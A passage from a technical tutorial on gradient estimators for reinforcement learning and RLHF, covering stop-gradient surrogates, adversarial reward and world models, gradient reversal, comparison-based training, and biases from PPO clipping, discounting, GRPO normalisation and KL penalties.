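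Foerster and colleagues designed the factor to give correct second and higher derivatives, which the usual surrogate does not. In their example, a coin lands heads with probability $\theta$, and the payoff is $1 - \theta$ for heads and $1 + \theta$ for tails. The second derivative of the expected payoff is −4, but applying the usual surrogate twice gives −2.

If one side is to anticipate how the other will respond, joint training needs the cross derivative, a second derivative that measures how the slope in $\theta$ changes as $\phi$ changes. For $\phi_1$ it is $p(1-p) = 0.09$. The two-term surrogate gives zero, because a stop-gradient blocks differentiation with respect to $\phi$ in one term and the other term doesn't contain $\theta$. The surrogate $B_\theta R_\phi$ gives the correct value. Foerster and colleagues tested their estimates on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which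 two agents repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. With 100,000 samples, the correlation with the exact values was 0.999 for first derivatives and 0.97 for second derivatives. They also trained agents that differentiated through each other's learning steps. These agents learned to cooperate with batches of 64 episodes, while an earlier version of the method needed about 4,000.

Subtracting the batch's average reward as a baseline is a common way to reduce noise, but it can accidentally remove the gradient for $\phi$. Suppose the program computes $B_\theta(h_j)\,(R_\phi(h_j) - \bar R_\phi)$ for each history, where $\bar R_\phi$ is the batch average. Because $B_\theta$ has the value 1, these terms add up to zero for every $\phi$, so the gradient in $\phi$ is exactly zero. Foerster and colleagues write the baseline $b$ as a separate term, $B_\theta R_\phi + (1 - B_\theta)\, b$. Since $1 -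 B_\theta$ has the value zero, the baseline affects the gradient for $\theta$ but not the gradient for $\phi$.

The other is a later version of the estimator. Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019), in *Loaded DiCE*, rearranged the sum over time steps so that a fitted estimate of future reward could replace the noisy sampled one. Let $G_t$ be the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode, and let $B_{\le t}$ and $B_{<t}$ be the factor for the actions up to step $t$, with and without the action at $t$. Then

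$$B\text{-surrogate} = G_0 + \sum_t \gamma^t \left(B_{\le t} - B_{<t}\right) G_t .$$

Farquhar and colleagues drop $G_0$ from their objective because it carries no derivatives. That is correct when the environment supplies the reward, but with a learned reward, the whole gradient for $\phi$ comes from $G_0$. The terms in the sum contribute nothing to it because each bracket is zero and multiplies $\nabla_\phi G_t$. A joint loss built from the published objective therefore needs $G_0$ restored, or the reward model will receive no gradient from the return.

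### Setting the signs

So far both gradients point uphill. To raise the return in $\theta$ and lower it in $\phi$, with software that minimises, the loss for one sampled history is

$$L(h) = -B_\theta(h)\, \mathrm{sg}\big(R_\phi(h)\big) + R_\phi(h).$$

The gradient in $\theta$ comes from the first term and is $-R_\phi(h)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(h)$. The software subtracts a multiple of it, so the two minus signs cancel and $\theta$ moves to raise the return. The gradient in $\phi$ comes from the second term and is $+\nabla_\phi R_\phi(h)$. The software subtracts a multiple of this too, so $\phi$ moves to lower the return.

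With a step size of 0.1 and exact averages, $\theta$ rises by 0.009, which takes $p$ from 0.9 to about 0.901. The reward for action 1 falls from 1 to 0.91, and the reward for action 2 falls from 0 to −0.01. The learned return drops from 0.9 to about 0.82, because the reward model's step has a much larger effect here than the policy's.

The stop-gradient in the first term is essential. Without it, that term would add $-\nabla_\phi R_\phi(h)$ to the gradient for $\phi$ and cancel the second term's contribution exactly, so the reward model would not change even though the policy would train normally.

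This loss equals $-R_\phi(h) + R_\phi(h) = 0$ for every history, whatever the parameters. The loss curve would therefore be flat, so the programmer has to record the average reward separately.

### The same signs for a world model

With a world model the reward $R(h)$ is given, and $\phi$ sits in the probabilities of the observations. Let $p_\phi(h)$ stand for the product of the model's probabilities for all the observations in a history. If the program samples its histories from the world model, the log-derivative step works for $\phi$ just as it does for $\theta$:

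$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(h)\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(h)\right].$$

In the thermostat example, the policy switches the heater on with probability $\theta = 0.8$, and in the model the heater warms the room with probability $\phi = 0.5$. Of the histories with a warm room, only "on, warm" has a probability that depends on $\phi$. It occurs in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the model's simulations and has a score of $1/\phi = 2$, so the average is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. This matches the slope of the learned return in $\phi$, which is $\theta$.

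*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) derives the same gradient one step at a time, with the reward and the expected return from the next state in place of $R(h)$. The paper points out that the model can be treated as a second policy, which takes the current state and the agent's action as input and chooses the next state and reward. Minimising the return with this gradient makes observations less likely if high returns follow them. The model's loss is $\lambda$ times the return, minus the log-likelihood of the recorded data. In the configurations with adversarial training, $\lambda$ was 0.0003, so the return term had a very small weight compared with the log-likelihood term.

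The return in the real environment depends on the policy and the environment, not on the model's predictions, so its gradient in $\phi$ is zero. A program can still compute $R(h)\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(h)$ on real histories, but the average is the gradient of a different quantity. If the heater really warms the room nine times in ten, "on, warm" occurs 72% of the time and the average is 0.72 × 2 = 1.44 instead of 0.8.

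Importance weights correct this, as they do for histories from an old policy. The weight is now the model's probability of the observations divided by their real probability. For "on, warm" this ratio is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556, which brings the average back to 0.8. The real probabilities are usually unknown, but a classifier can estimate the ratio. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains one to tell real transitions from simulated ones. For a warm room after switching the heater on, the ideal classifier would put the chance of a real transition at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64, and the odds, 0.64 to 0.36, equal the ratio of real to simulated probability.

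Eysenbach and colleagues use the logarithm of this ratio in the reward to penalize unrealistic transitions, rather than using the ratio as an importance weight. They sample histories from the model and train both the model and the policy to maximize the same objective. They call this a cooperative game, in contrast to work where the model and the policy have opposing objectives. The reward depends on $\phi$ through the ratio, so the product rule adds a direct term to the gradient. A program can omit this term because it equals minus the average score of the model's own samples, which is zero.

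In the table, $B_\phi(h)$ is the factor $\exp(\log p_\phi(h) - \mathrm{sg}(\log p_\phi(h)))$ for a world model that generates the histories. All the losses are written for an optimiser that minimises them.

| Choice for $\phi$ | Loss with a reward model | Loss with a world model | Effect of the return on $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign as $\theta$ | $-B_\theta R_\phi$ | $-B_\theta B_\phi R$ | The model becomes more optimistic about what the policy does |
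| Opposite sign | $-B_\theta\, \mathrm{sg}(R_\phi) + R_\phi$ | $-B_\theta R + B_\phi R$ | The model becomes more pessimistic about what the policy does |
| Stop-gradient | $-B_\theta\, \mathrm{sg}(R_\phi)$ | $-B_\theta R$ | None |

The policy's gradient is the same in all three rows. With the stop-gradient, only recorded evidence updates $\phi$, as in the usual forms of RLHF. If the learned return enters both updates with the same sign and no evidence constrains the reward model, the model can raise that return without limit by increasing its own scores.

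The data-fit term has a plus sign in every row because it is always a loss to minimise. If a programmer negates the reward model's entire loss to flip the sign of another term, the data-fit term flips too, and training makes the model fit the data worse.

Comparisons do not fix the zero point of the scores, so an opposite-signed reward model can keep lowering $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ together indefinitely without worsening the fit to the data. Such an adversary therefore needs a reference policy whose return it must not lower at the same time.

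### Why the opposite-signed loss is a game

The opposite-signed loss is zero everywhere but has a non-zero gradient, which is impossible for an ordinary function. No formula without stop-gradients has the same gradient, unless changing the policy's parameters doesn't affect the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and vice versa.

Suppose a function $L(\theta, \phi)$ had the slopes that the minimiser needs:

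$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = -\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = +\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}.$$

Differentiate the left equation with respect to $\phi$ and the right one with respect to $\theta$:

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \phi\, \partial \theta} = -\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial \phi\, \partial \theta}, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta\, \partial \phi} = +\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial \theta\, \partial \phi}.$$

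The order of differentiation does not matter for functions with continuous second derivatives, so the two left-hand sides are equal. The cross derivative of $J$ therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero. If it is zero everywhere, $J$ is the sum of a function of $\theta$ and a function of $\phi$, and the reward model has no effect on which policy is best. With many parameters, the argument applies to each pair of one parameter from $\theta$ and one from $\phi$.

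The thermostat example shows the contradiction. Its learned return is $\theta\phi + 0.1(1 - \theta)$, which has a cross derivative of 1. The required slopes of $L$ are $-(\phi - 0.1)$ in $\theta$ and $\theta$ in $\phi$. Suppose we start at $\theta = 0$ and $\phi = 0$ and go around the square of possible values. Raising $\theta$ to 1 adds 0.1 to $L$, and raising $\phi$ to 1 adds 1. Lowering $\theta$ back to 0 then adds 0.9, and lowering $\phi$ back to 0 adds nothing. $L$ has risen by 2 when we return to the starting point, which is impossible for a function with one value at each point.

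The proof does not apply to losses with stop-gradients, because these separate an expression's value from its derivative. *Storchastic* (2021) formalises this with one operator that stops gradients and another that evaluates an expression. Evaluating a stopped quantity leaves its value unchanged, so an expression and its evaluated version can have the same value but different derivatives.

The opposite-signed loss defines a zero-sum game in which one player chooses $\theta$ to make $J$ large and the other chooses $\phi$ to make it small. The game stays zero-sum when we add a data-fit term, because the term doesn't contain $\theta$ and we can include it in the objective for both players without affecting the policy's choices. For the same reason, its cross derivative is zero, so adding it can't make an ordinary loss work.

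The stop-gradient row of the table fails the same test if $\phi$ is being updated. The policy's slope is then $-\partial J/\partial\theta$ and the model's is the slope of the data-fit term, and their mixed derivatives again differ. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the reward model learns from fresh comparisons while the policy trains, so the method is a game, although not a zero-sum one. Freezing $\phi$ turns it back into ordinary optimisation. The same-sign row always has an ordinary loss, $-J$, and giving $\phi$ a smaller positive weight only reduces its step size.

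A small enough exact gradient descent step lowers an ordinary loss unless the gradient is already zero, but this is not guaranteed in a game.

### Gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) met the same problem with signs in image recognition and solved it inside the network. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, they set out to train a classifier on labelled images from one source, such as synthetic pictures, and use it on unlabelled images from another, such as photographs. Their network has three parts. A feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers, a label predictor uses these numbers to guess what the image shows, and a domain classifier uses them to guess which source the image came from. The domain classifier should minimise its errors, but the feature extractor should maximise them so that the features look alike for both sources.

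Ganin and Lempitsky put a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer returns its input unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the backward pass, where $\lambda$ is a positive number that the programmer chooses. The domain classifier therefore trains to lower its loss, while the feature extractor trains to raise that loss. They note that without the minus sign, training would make the features of the two sources more different.

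They describe the layer as a "pseudo-function" with two incompatible equations, $R_\lambda(x) = x$ and $dR_\lambda/dx = -\lambda$. In the notation used here, a stop-gradient reconciles them:

$$\mathrm{rev}_\lambda(x) = (1 + \lambda)\, \mathrm{sg}(x) - \lambda x.$$

The value of $\mathrm{rev}_\lambda(x)$ is $(1 + \lambda)x - \lambda x = x$, and its slope is $-\lambda$. For a policy and a reward model, the opposite-signed loss becomes $-B_\theta(h)\, \mathrm{rev}_1(R_\phi(h))$. It has the same gradients as before, but its value is $-R_\phi(h)$, so the reported loss is minus the sampled return.

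The data-fit term has to bypass the gradient reversal layer, or the reversed gradient would train the reward model to mispredict the comparisons. Ganin and Lempitsky's label predictor likewise connects directly to the features.

The position of $\lambda$ also matters. In the 2014 version, $\lambda$ is part of the layer, so it scales the adversarial gradient to the feature extractor but not the domain classifier's gradient. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) has the layer multiply by −1 and puts $\lambda$ in front of the domain loss, which scales both gradients. For the reward model, a $\lambda$ in the layer changes only how strongly the reward model is trained against the policy, whereas a factor in front of the whole return term also scales the policy's gradient.

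One pass through a network with a reversal layer updates both sets of parameters at once. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) originally used three separate training steps and a setting for how often to repeat one of them. A single step with a reversal layer performed about as well at labelling image regions, trained faster and didn't need that setting. RAMBO, in contrast, alternates between updating the policy and updating the model.

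### When the policy and the reward model share weights

Using opposite signs requires $\theta$ and $\phi$ to be separate parameters. Lu and colleagues put the policy and the reward model into a single language model, which acts as both "player" and "referee". Applying the opposite-signed loss to such a model would give each shared weight two gradient terms, and the weight could follow only their sum.

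Suppose one weight $w$ sets both the probability of action 1, $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w)$, and its reward, $w$. Action 2 has a reward of 0. At $w = 1$, $p$ is about 0.73. The policy's part of the gradient, $p(1-p)w$, is about 0.20 and pushes $w$ up. The reward model's part is $p$, or 0.73, and with its sign reversed it pushes $w$ down. The total is −0.53, so $w$ falls and the policy takes action 1 less often, even though the reward model gives that action the higher score. With the same sign for both parts, the total would be 0.93, which is the ordinary derivative of $J$ with respect to $w$.

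Partial cancellation also occurs in Ganin and Lempitsky's network, where the shared feature extractor receives the gradient of the label loss minus $\lambda$ times that of the domain loss. The two terms oppose each other for a feature that helps to recognise objects but also reveals the source of the image, and their relative strength depends on $\lambda$. Ganin and Lempitsky intended this compromise. For a policy and a reward model, separate weights usually make more sense. If the two have to share early layers, a stop-gradient on the output of those layers can confine the adversarial gradient to the reward model's own final layers.

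### Comparing two samples from one policy

Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, a page from Paul Christiano's AI control blog, describes a training method in which shared weights and opposite signs don't conflict. The method trains a policy directly on comparisons between actions, without first turning them into scores. Let $C(a, a')$ be a number between −1 and 1 that is positive if $a$ is better than $a'$. This function is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the actions flips its sign: $C(a, a') = -C(a', a)$.

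Suppose the policy produces two independent samples, $a$ and $a'$, and the program tries to maximise the average of $C(a, a')$. By symmetry, each pair is as likely as the same pair in reverse order, and their comparisons cancel. The average is zero for every policy, good or bad, so its full gradient is zero as well. Christiano's rule is therefore to differentiate with respect to the first argument only:

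$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[C(a, a')\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\right].$$

In the two-action problem, let $C$ be 1 if $a$ is action 1 and $a'$ is action 2, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if they are the same. At $p = 0.9$, each of the two mixed pairs has probability 0.09. The scores are 0.1 for action 1 and −0.9 for action 2, so the gradient through the first argument is 0.09 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.09 × (−1) × (−0.9) = 0.09. The gradient through the second argument is −0.09. If a program includes the log-probabilities of both samples, the two gradients cancel on average, so the factor $B_\theta$ in the code should contain only the first sample, which gives $B_\theta(a)\, C(a, a')$.

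A reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 gives the same result, 0.09. The results match because, when the comparison is a difference between two values, $C(a, a') = V(a) - V(a')$, the term $V(a')$ is independent of $a$ and acts as a baseline. The rule then gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average $V$.

We can also treat the two samples as the moves of two players with separate parameters, one raising the average of $C$ and the other lowering it. If their parameters are equal, antisymmetry makes their steps equal. The gradient through the second argument is −0.09, and flipping its sign gives the second player's step direction, 0.09, which matches the first player's. One set of weights can therefore serve as both players, as Christiano notes. Flipping the sign of the second gradient and adding it to the first gives 0.18, twice the one-sided gradient, which is equivalent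 to using a larger step size.

The rule still works if no value function fits the comparisons. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, so no set of values can match all three results. Suppose a policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Against another sample from this policy, paper wins 50% of the time and loses 20%, so its average score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rock averages −0.1 and scissors −0.2. The rule therefore raises the probability of paper. As paper becomes more common, scissors begin to do better, and the direction of the update changes.

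Christiano argues that if training of this kind converges, it converges to the minimax equilibrium, the policy with the best guaranteed result against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each move a third of the time. He thinks this is the only solution that could make sense for comparisons, though he allows that even this one might not. He defends it on the grounds that if you replace an action the equilibrium uses, there is always some plausible third option against which the original action does better than its replacement. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) later developed SPO, a training method that aims for such an equilibrium, and its test cases included intransitive preferences.

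The application that Christiano considers most important replaces the human judge with a fitted comparison function $C_\phi$. He expects this to work better than predicting scores for single outputs, especially early in training, when all the outputs are poor. Training $C_\phi$ against the policy would also require drawing the second sample from a different policy. If both samples come from the same policy, the average of $C_\phi(a, a')$ is zero for every $\phi$, so its gradient with respect to $\phi$ is zero under either sign.

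## What makes the gradient estimate biased

Practitioners often bias the gradient estimate on purpose, because an unbiased estimator is too noisy or needs too many fresh samples. Sometimes they bias it by accident, with code that only looks like the right formula. Some of these biases change only the size of the steps, which adjusting the learning rate can correct, but others change the policy that training produces.

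### Stale samples and clipping

Sampling histories is slow, so a program usually takes several gradient steps on each batch. Even the first step may use samples from a slightly different policy. As *Off-Policy RL* explains, the machines that generate replies may lag a few updates behind the machines that train, or run different code at a lower numerical precision. Importance weights again correct for the difference. With $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy that produced the histories:

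$$w(h) = \frac{\pi_\theta(h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(h)}, \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[w(h)\, R(h)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(h)\right].$$

Weighting keeps the average of the estimate exact but increases its variance. In the earlier example, where the probability of action 1 rose from 0.2 to 0.5, a weighted estimate has a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.0625 for a fresh sample. The variance can be much larger for long histories, because the weight is a product with one factor per action. Suppose each word in a 500-word reply is a choice between two words, and training has moved the probability of the first from 0.45 to 0.50. The average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is about 152, so a few replies with very large weights dominate the batch.

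Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, limits the weights. Its objective, which Lambert sets out, is

$$\min\Big(w A,\; \mathrm{clip}(w,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\Big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage, the reward minus a baseline, and clipping replaces any weight outside the range with the nearest limit. The inventors of PPO settled on $\varepsilon = 0.2$ after also trying 0.1 and 0.3, according to *Off-Policy RL*, and most later users kept that value.

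On the first step with fresh samples, every weight is 1, so clipping does nothing. On later steps, it can remove the gradient. In the example, action 1 has a weight of 2.5, which PPO clips to 1.2. With no baseline, its term is the clipped weight times the reward, 1.2 × 1, which is constant in $\theta$ and so has zero gradient. Action 2 has a reward of 0, so the average gradient is 0 instead of 0.25. PPO clips the weights to keep the policy close to the one that produced the data.

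A program can instead clip the weight inside a stop-gradient and multiply it by $\log \pi_\theta(h)\, A$. Action 1 then still contributes, and the average is 0.2 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.12. *Off-Policy RL* reports that the AI companies MiniMax and Meta use this version with only an upper limit on the weight, and that it works better with old samples. The estimate is still biased, and drawing more samples does not remove the bias.

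With clipping, adding a constant to every reward also changes the average gradient. If weights have only an upper limit of 1.2, action 2 keeps its correct weight of 0.625. When the rewards are 3 and 2 instead of 1 and 0, action 1 contributes 0.2 × 1.2 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.36 and action 2 contributes −0.8 × 0.625 × 0.5 × 2 = −0.50. The average gradient is −0.14, so the policy moves towards the worse action. Without clipping, it is 0.25 for both sets of rewards. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of a reward model, so a program that clips should centre the scores first.

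If the same loss trains the reward model, the reward model's gradient must also include the weights. In the example, the correct derivative for $\phi_1$ is 0.5. PPO's clipped expression gives 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 for $\phi_1$ and zero for $\theta$, so the reward model would keep training after the policy had stopped changing.

Dividing each weight by the batch's average weight is another way to reduce noise. This biases the estimate for any finite batch, but the bias disappears as the batch grows. *Off-Policy RL* reports trying this on a toy problem without success.

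### Discounting and learned critics

A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Number the steps from 0, and let $Q_t$ be the expected reward from step $t$ onwards, with the discount starting afresh at $t$. The exact gradient of the discounted return is

$$\nabla_\theta J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, Q_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{<t})\Big].$$

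Most implementations keep the discount inside $Q_t$ but drop the factor $\gamma^t$ in front. Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. They use the same test of mixed derivatives that shows the opposite-signed game has no ordinary loss.

Their counterexample has two decisions. At the first, action 1 leads to the second decision and action 2 ends the episode with no reward. At the second, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns nothing. Separate parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ set the probabilities of action 1, $p_1 = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta_1)$ and $p_2 = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta_2)$. The usual update has the components

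$$F_1 = \gamma\, p_1(1-p_1)\, p_2, \qquad F_2 = p_1\, p_2(1-p_2).$$

The first component matches the gradient of the discounted return, $\gamma p_1 p_2$, and the second matches the gradient of the undiscounted return, $p_1 p_2$. The derivative of $F_1$ with respect to $\theta_2$ is $\gamma$ times the derivative of $F_2$ with respect to $\theta_1$, so the update fails the test at every point if $\gamma$ is below 1.

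An update that follows no function's gradient can lead to the worst possible policy, as an example from Nota and Thomas shows. One parameter sets the probability $p$ of action 1 at every step. At the first step, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives −1. At the second, action 1 gives −2 but leads to a later reward of 100, while action 2 gives 2 but leads to a later reward of −100. With $\gamma = 0$, $Q_t$ counts only the immediate reward, so the first step contributes $2p(1-p)$ to the update and the second contributes $-4p(1-p)$.

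The sum is always negative, so the policy approaches one that always takes action 2. That policy has a discounted return of −1 and an undiscounted return of −99, the lowest possible on both measures. With the exact formula, the second step would have a weight of zero, and $p$ would rise. A discount of zero is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples are possible at 0.99 or higher when episodes are long.

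Nota and Thomas also checked the eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular library. All eight leave out the factor $\gamma^t$, and only one of the eight original papers mentions this. Their proof does not cover all eight complete algorithms, because some reuse old data or add other terms. PPO's surrogate for a fixed batch also does have a gradient. These methods work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas leave open the question of why. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient.

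Restoring the $\gamma^t$ factor removes the bias, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it gives step 500 a weight of 0.007, so late decisions contribute little to training. Setting $\gamma = 1$ avoids the problem, and Lambert says this is the normal choice in RLHF.

A learned critic can also add bias. A critic $V$ is a model that predicts future reward, and many programs use it so that they don't have to wait for the end of the episode. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, describe the one-step estimate of the advantage:

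$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{<t+1}) - V(h_{<t}).$$

The last term is a baseline, so its errors don't change the gradient on average. The middle term replaces the real future reward and depends on the action, so its errors bias the gradient. If action 1 in the two-action problem leads to a later reward of 1 and the critic predicts 0.6, the gradient falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Generalized advantage estimation sums these estimates over later steps, with weights set by a number $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the predicted future rewards cancel and the critic is only a baseline. Lower values reduce noise but increase the bias from the critic's errors.

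### Group averages, standard deviations and length

In current language-model training, the policy often writes several replies to the same prompt, and the program compares their rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, uses the group's average reward as a baseline. That average includes the reward of the reply it helps to judge, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. The effect is small. Let $\bar R$ be the average over a group of $n$ replies and $b_i$ the average over the other $n-1$. Then

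$$R_i - \bar R = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)(R_i - b_i).$$

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the leave-one-out baseline $b_i$ gives an unbiased gradient estimate, so using the group average instead scales the correct gradient by $1 - 1/n$. With eight replies, the update is 87.5% of its correct size on every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate compensates. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives the same factor for right-or-wrong rewards.

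GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the objective. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. In a very large group, the average reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\, 2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}.$$

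*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives this limit, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives a similar proof. GRPO therefore raises the average of $2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$ over prompts instead of the average success rate.

Groups are small in practice. Bay and Yearick give an exact sum for the average update with any group size, and the middle column below follows from it. Each entry gives the average update as a multiple of $\nabla_\theta\, p$.

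| Success probability $p$ | Group average only, 8 replies | Also divided by standard deviation, 8 replies | Also divided by standard deviation, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.875 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.875 | 2.47 | 4.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.875 | 2.61 | 10.05 |

The extra weight on hard prompts is much smaller with eight replies per prompt than in the limit of infinitely many, because most groups of eight replies to a hard prompt contain no right answer and so produce no update. At $p = 0.05$, this is true of 66% of groups. The weight stays below $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$ however hard the prompt is.

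Even this moderate weighting can make GRPO favour a step that lowers the average success rate. Suppose a step would raise the success rate on one prompt from 0.050 to 0.060 and lower it on another from 0.500 to 0.488. The average would fall, because the loss of 0.012 is larger than the gain of 0.010. With groups of eight, GRPO multiplies the gain by 2.47 and the loss by 1.86, which gives 0.0247 and 0.0223, so it favours the step.

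Bay and Yearick estimated that dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of the gradient on extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7% in the large-group objective, using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. They also simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, each with its own single parameter. GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, stalled on them. This suggests that the bias can be useful, although prompts in a real language model share parameters and so can compete.

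Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain success rate. A policy flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would maximise all of them.

Removing the division also shrinks the update. For groups with one right answer, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the update shrinks by a factor of nearly three in groups of 8 and up to ten in groups of 64 to 128. An experiment that drops the division without adjusting the learning rate therefore changes two things at once.

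*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) measured how the division changes where training ends, using a bonus for diverse answers. With groups of four, the calculated end point was 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.695. On a benchmark of opinion questions, the division made the result slightly worse with groups of four and had no clear effect with groups of two.

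In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. A reward model that scores one reply slightly higher then has the same effect on the policy as one that scores it much higher. If the reward model is trained against the policy, this also breaks the symmetry of the game, because the reward model lowers the learned return while the policy no longer follows that return's gradient.

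The original form of GRPO also divides each reply's summed log-probability by its number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces. Each reply's update becomes

$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of reply $i$. Suppose the group's average reward is 0.5, so a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5. A wrong answer with 100 tokens then has a coefficient of −0.005, and one with 400 tokens has a coefficient of −0.00125. Both answers are equally wrong, but the update discourages the long one only a quarter as strongly. Among right answers it favours short ones. Dividing by the same fixed number for every reply removes this bias.

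### A divergence penalty inside the loss

A divergence penalty has no effect on average if the program only differentiates the sampled log-ratios, because this misses the score term. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found losses of this general kind in open-source RLHF software, including the libraries TRL and Open Instruct, and in the pseudocode of well-known papers. They compared three estimates of the divergence, which practitioners often call k1, k2 and k3. With $\ell = \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for the log-ratio of a sampled reply, these are

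$$k_1 = \ell, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \ell^2, \qquad k_3 = \ell + e^{-\ell} - 1.$$

The extra part of k3 averages zero, so it leaves the average value unchanged and usually reduces the noise. Differentiating k3 is a different matter. The log-ratio again contributes nothing on average, and the whole gradient comes from the added term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta k_3\right] = -\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \nabla_\theta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right).$$

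This is the gradient of the divergence in the other direction. In the earlier example, where the divergence is 0.223 and its slope is −0.347, the three estimates average:

| Estimate | Average value | Average slope when differentiated |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.223 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.265 | −0.347 |
| k3 | 0.223 | −0.300 |

k2 is the only estimator with the wrong average value, but also the only one whose gradient is correct on average. Its gradient is $\ell\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$, which is the missing score term. The surrogate $\mathrm{sg}(\ell) \log \pi_\theta(y)$ has the same gradient, and $B_\theta(y)\, \ell$, where $B_\theta(y)$ is the factor from the joint loss, has the same gradient on average. Another option is to subtract $\beta\, \mathrm{sg}(\ell)$ from the reward and use the ordinary policy gradient. Lambert says that leave-one-out methods usually do this, while GRPO puts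 the penalty in the loss.

Tang and Munos point out that the pull of k3 towards the reference is accidental. Multiplying the added term by 2 to adjust the noise doubles the penalty's gradient without changing its average value, and removing the term removes the pull.

Both directions of the divergence are smallest when the policy equals the reference, so the difference between them matters most when the rewards pull the policy away from it. Suppose the reference picks each of two actions half the time, action 1 has reward 1, action 2 has reward 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The best policy under the intended penalty takes action 2 about once in 22,000 tries, whereas differentiating k3 leads to a policy that takes it about once in 21.

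Tang and Munos trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and found that k3 and the correct gradient gave a similar trade-off between reward and divergence. The policy stayed close to the reference, where the two directions are nearly equal. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model by minimising the divergence. The policy started far from its target, and k3 made little progress while the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence.

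Long replies create another error. Many programs compute a separate penalty for each token and add up the gradients. This misses the effect of an early token on the divergence at later ones. With $\ell_s$ for the log-ratio of token $s$ and $T$ for the length of the reply, the full gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\sum_{s=t}^{T} \ell_s\Big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big].$$

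Token-by-token programs keep only $\ell_t$ from the inner sum. In the imitation experiment, estimates of the full gradient reduced the divergence faster than the best token-by-token version, and faster still with noise reduction. Lambert notes that many recent training runs for reasoning turn the penalty off, so these errors don't affect them.

### Functions of an average

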